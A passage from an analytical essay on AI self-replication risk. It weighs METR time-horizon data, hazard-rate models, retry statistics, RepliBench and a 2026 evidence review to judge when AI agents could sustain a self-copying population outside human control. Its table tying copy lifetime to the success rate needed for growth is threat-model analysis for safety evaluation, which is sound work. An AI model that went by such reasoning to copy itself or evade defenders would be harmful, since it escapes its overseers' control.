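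That factor is uncertain, because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month and the longer horizon was close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. Shorter horizons are imprecise too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, an almost fourfold range. Still, both the older and newer measurements suggest that the constant-risk calculation overstates how dependable agents are.

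Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a curve on which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the scale and *k* determines how the risk changes. A *k* of 1 means a constant risk, and a lower *k* means that it declines. The estimates were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, the value in the table's last column. For people, *k* was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

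This revision supports both sides of the dispute about reliability. It puts 99% reliability about ten doublings beyond the 50% horizon, which would take three and a half to six years at the same pace. It also makes occasional success on very long tasks more likely, and that is what matters for a population that can tolerate failure.

However, neither column is a measurement. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

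### What the averages hide

An agent's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and its chance of success can vary widely from one task to the next. METR ran GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

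Retries could therefore help with only some of the tasks. With ten tries at each task, an agent with an even chance on every try would succeed at least once on 99.9% of tasks on average, but if a third of the tasks really are impossible for it, it cannot succeed on more than about 67%.

Other analyses of METR's data support the same conclusion. Zhao cites one in which repeated runs of a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. In another, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if the risk of failure were constant and the same for all tasks.

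GPT-5 completed some two-hour tasks every time, so an agent with a 14-minute figure can still be dependable on some much longer tasks. A population might do well by sticking to work its members can do, such as configuring one familiar type of server. But if adding a unit requires even one step they can never do, a high success rate on the other steps won't help.

But METR typically runs each task six times, which is too few to show which tasks agents can do reliably and which they can't do at all. An agent with a true success rate as low as 61% could plausibly succeed six times in a row. An agent that succeeds once in 42 tries would fail all six runs 87% of the time. Agents could therefore succeed often enough to sustain a population even at a task that seems impossible in METR's tests.

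### Disagreements about facts

People who doubt that a self-sustaining population is near usually point to steps that agents cannot yet do reliably. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments, stresses this unreliability at key steps. Those who worry that such a population could arrive sooner, including Qu and colleagues, reply that attempts take few resources and that copies can be replaced. Measurements could settle much of this dispute.

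The first unknown is the loss rate. Suppose a complete attempt takes four hours, each success adds one copy, and attempts are independent and equally hard. The pass@10 that a population needs to sustain itself then depends heavily on how long its copies last.

| Average life of a copy | Growth threshold per attempt | Equivalent pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17% | 84% |
| 3 days | 5.6% | 44% |
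| 1 week | 2.4% | 21% |
| 30 days | 0.6% | 5% |

An agent with a pass@10 of 50% on complete attempts would sustain a population if copies lasted three days but not if they lasted one. A skeptic who expects defenders to find copies within a day and an evaluator who expects them to take a week can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test result. RepliBench cannot resolve this disagreement because it measures what agents can do, not how quickly anyone would stop them.

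How much is lost when an attempt fails is another factual question, and the loss is usually greater for paid work than for copying. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* points out that high reliability also matters when an operation is expensive whether or not it succeeds, such as moving a large ship. Copying a small text file costs almost nothing, and renting a powerful server falls somewhere in between.

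The third question is how independent the failures are. If all the agents lack the same skill, skeptics are right to discount retries. Evaluators could learn more about this by reporting the result of every try on every task instead of a single pass@10 figure.

### Disagreements about evidence and purpose

Better measurements would not end every disagreement, because people also differ on what a test is for. A lenient test is useful for ruling danger out, since an agent that fails under easy conditions, with many tries, will probably fail under harder ones. Passing it is much weaker evidence that an agent is dangerous. Passing a strict test is stronger evidence of danger, but failing one does less to rule danger out. The Institute designed RepliBench mainly to support claims of inability, so the easy tasks a critic might object to serve that purpose by making a failing score more informative.

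Kurtzer's similar objection to Anthropic's copying test is stronger, because Anthropic used a success to support its warning. Easy conditions make that success less impressive, although they would have made a failure more reassuring.

People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control. It rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. Only two studies dealt with autonomous replication. One provided weak evidence that near-future AI would be capable of it and the other provided weak evidence against, so the paper gave the ability its lowest rating, "speculative".

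This rating is a judgment of how good the evidence is, not of how likely the ability is. It is also out of date, because Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025 and covered systems released by the middle of that year. The ratings therefore leave out the copying experiments of 2026, which would add considerable evidence that agents can copy themselves, though their simplified targets would probably still get low ratings for realism.

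Pan and colleagues found that a model could often copy itself when it already had access to the target, while the Institute found that no model could do everything on its list. Both results can be true because Pan and colleagues tested only one part of the replication process covered by the Institute's full list.

None of the 19 studies rated highly for realism. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to produce highly realistic evidence for the most dangerous abilities, since the most realistic test of a self-sustaining population would be to release one. A skeptic who insists on a real-world demonstration is therefore asking for a test that nobody should run. Evaluators can make the opposite mistake by treating every success in a simplified test as a warning and every failure as a sign that the test was too hard, so that no result could reassure them.

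Uuk and colleagues favor a precautionary approach, in which weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm is a reason to look for better evidence. How much evidence is enough depends on the proposed action. If the danger is real and a safeguard would prevent the harm, the safeguard is worth its cost when the probability of the danger is greater than that cost divided by the harm prevented. A 5% chance of danger therefore justifies the safeguard if the ratio is 1%, but not if it is 20%.

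Two people who agree that the chance is 5% can therefore still disagree about what to do. The measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend, such as independent testing and incident reporting systems, are cheap enough that one success in ten tries may justify them. Withholding a valuable model from release costs much more, so it calls for better evidence of how often complete attempts succeed and how long the copies would last.
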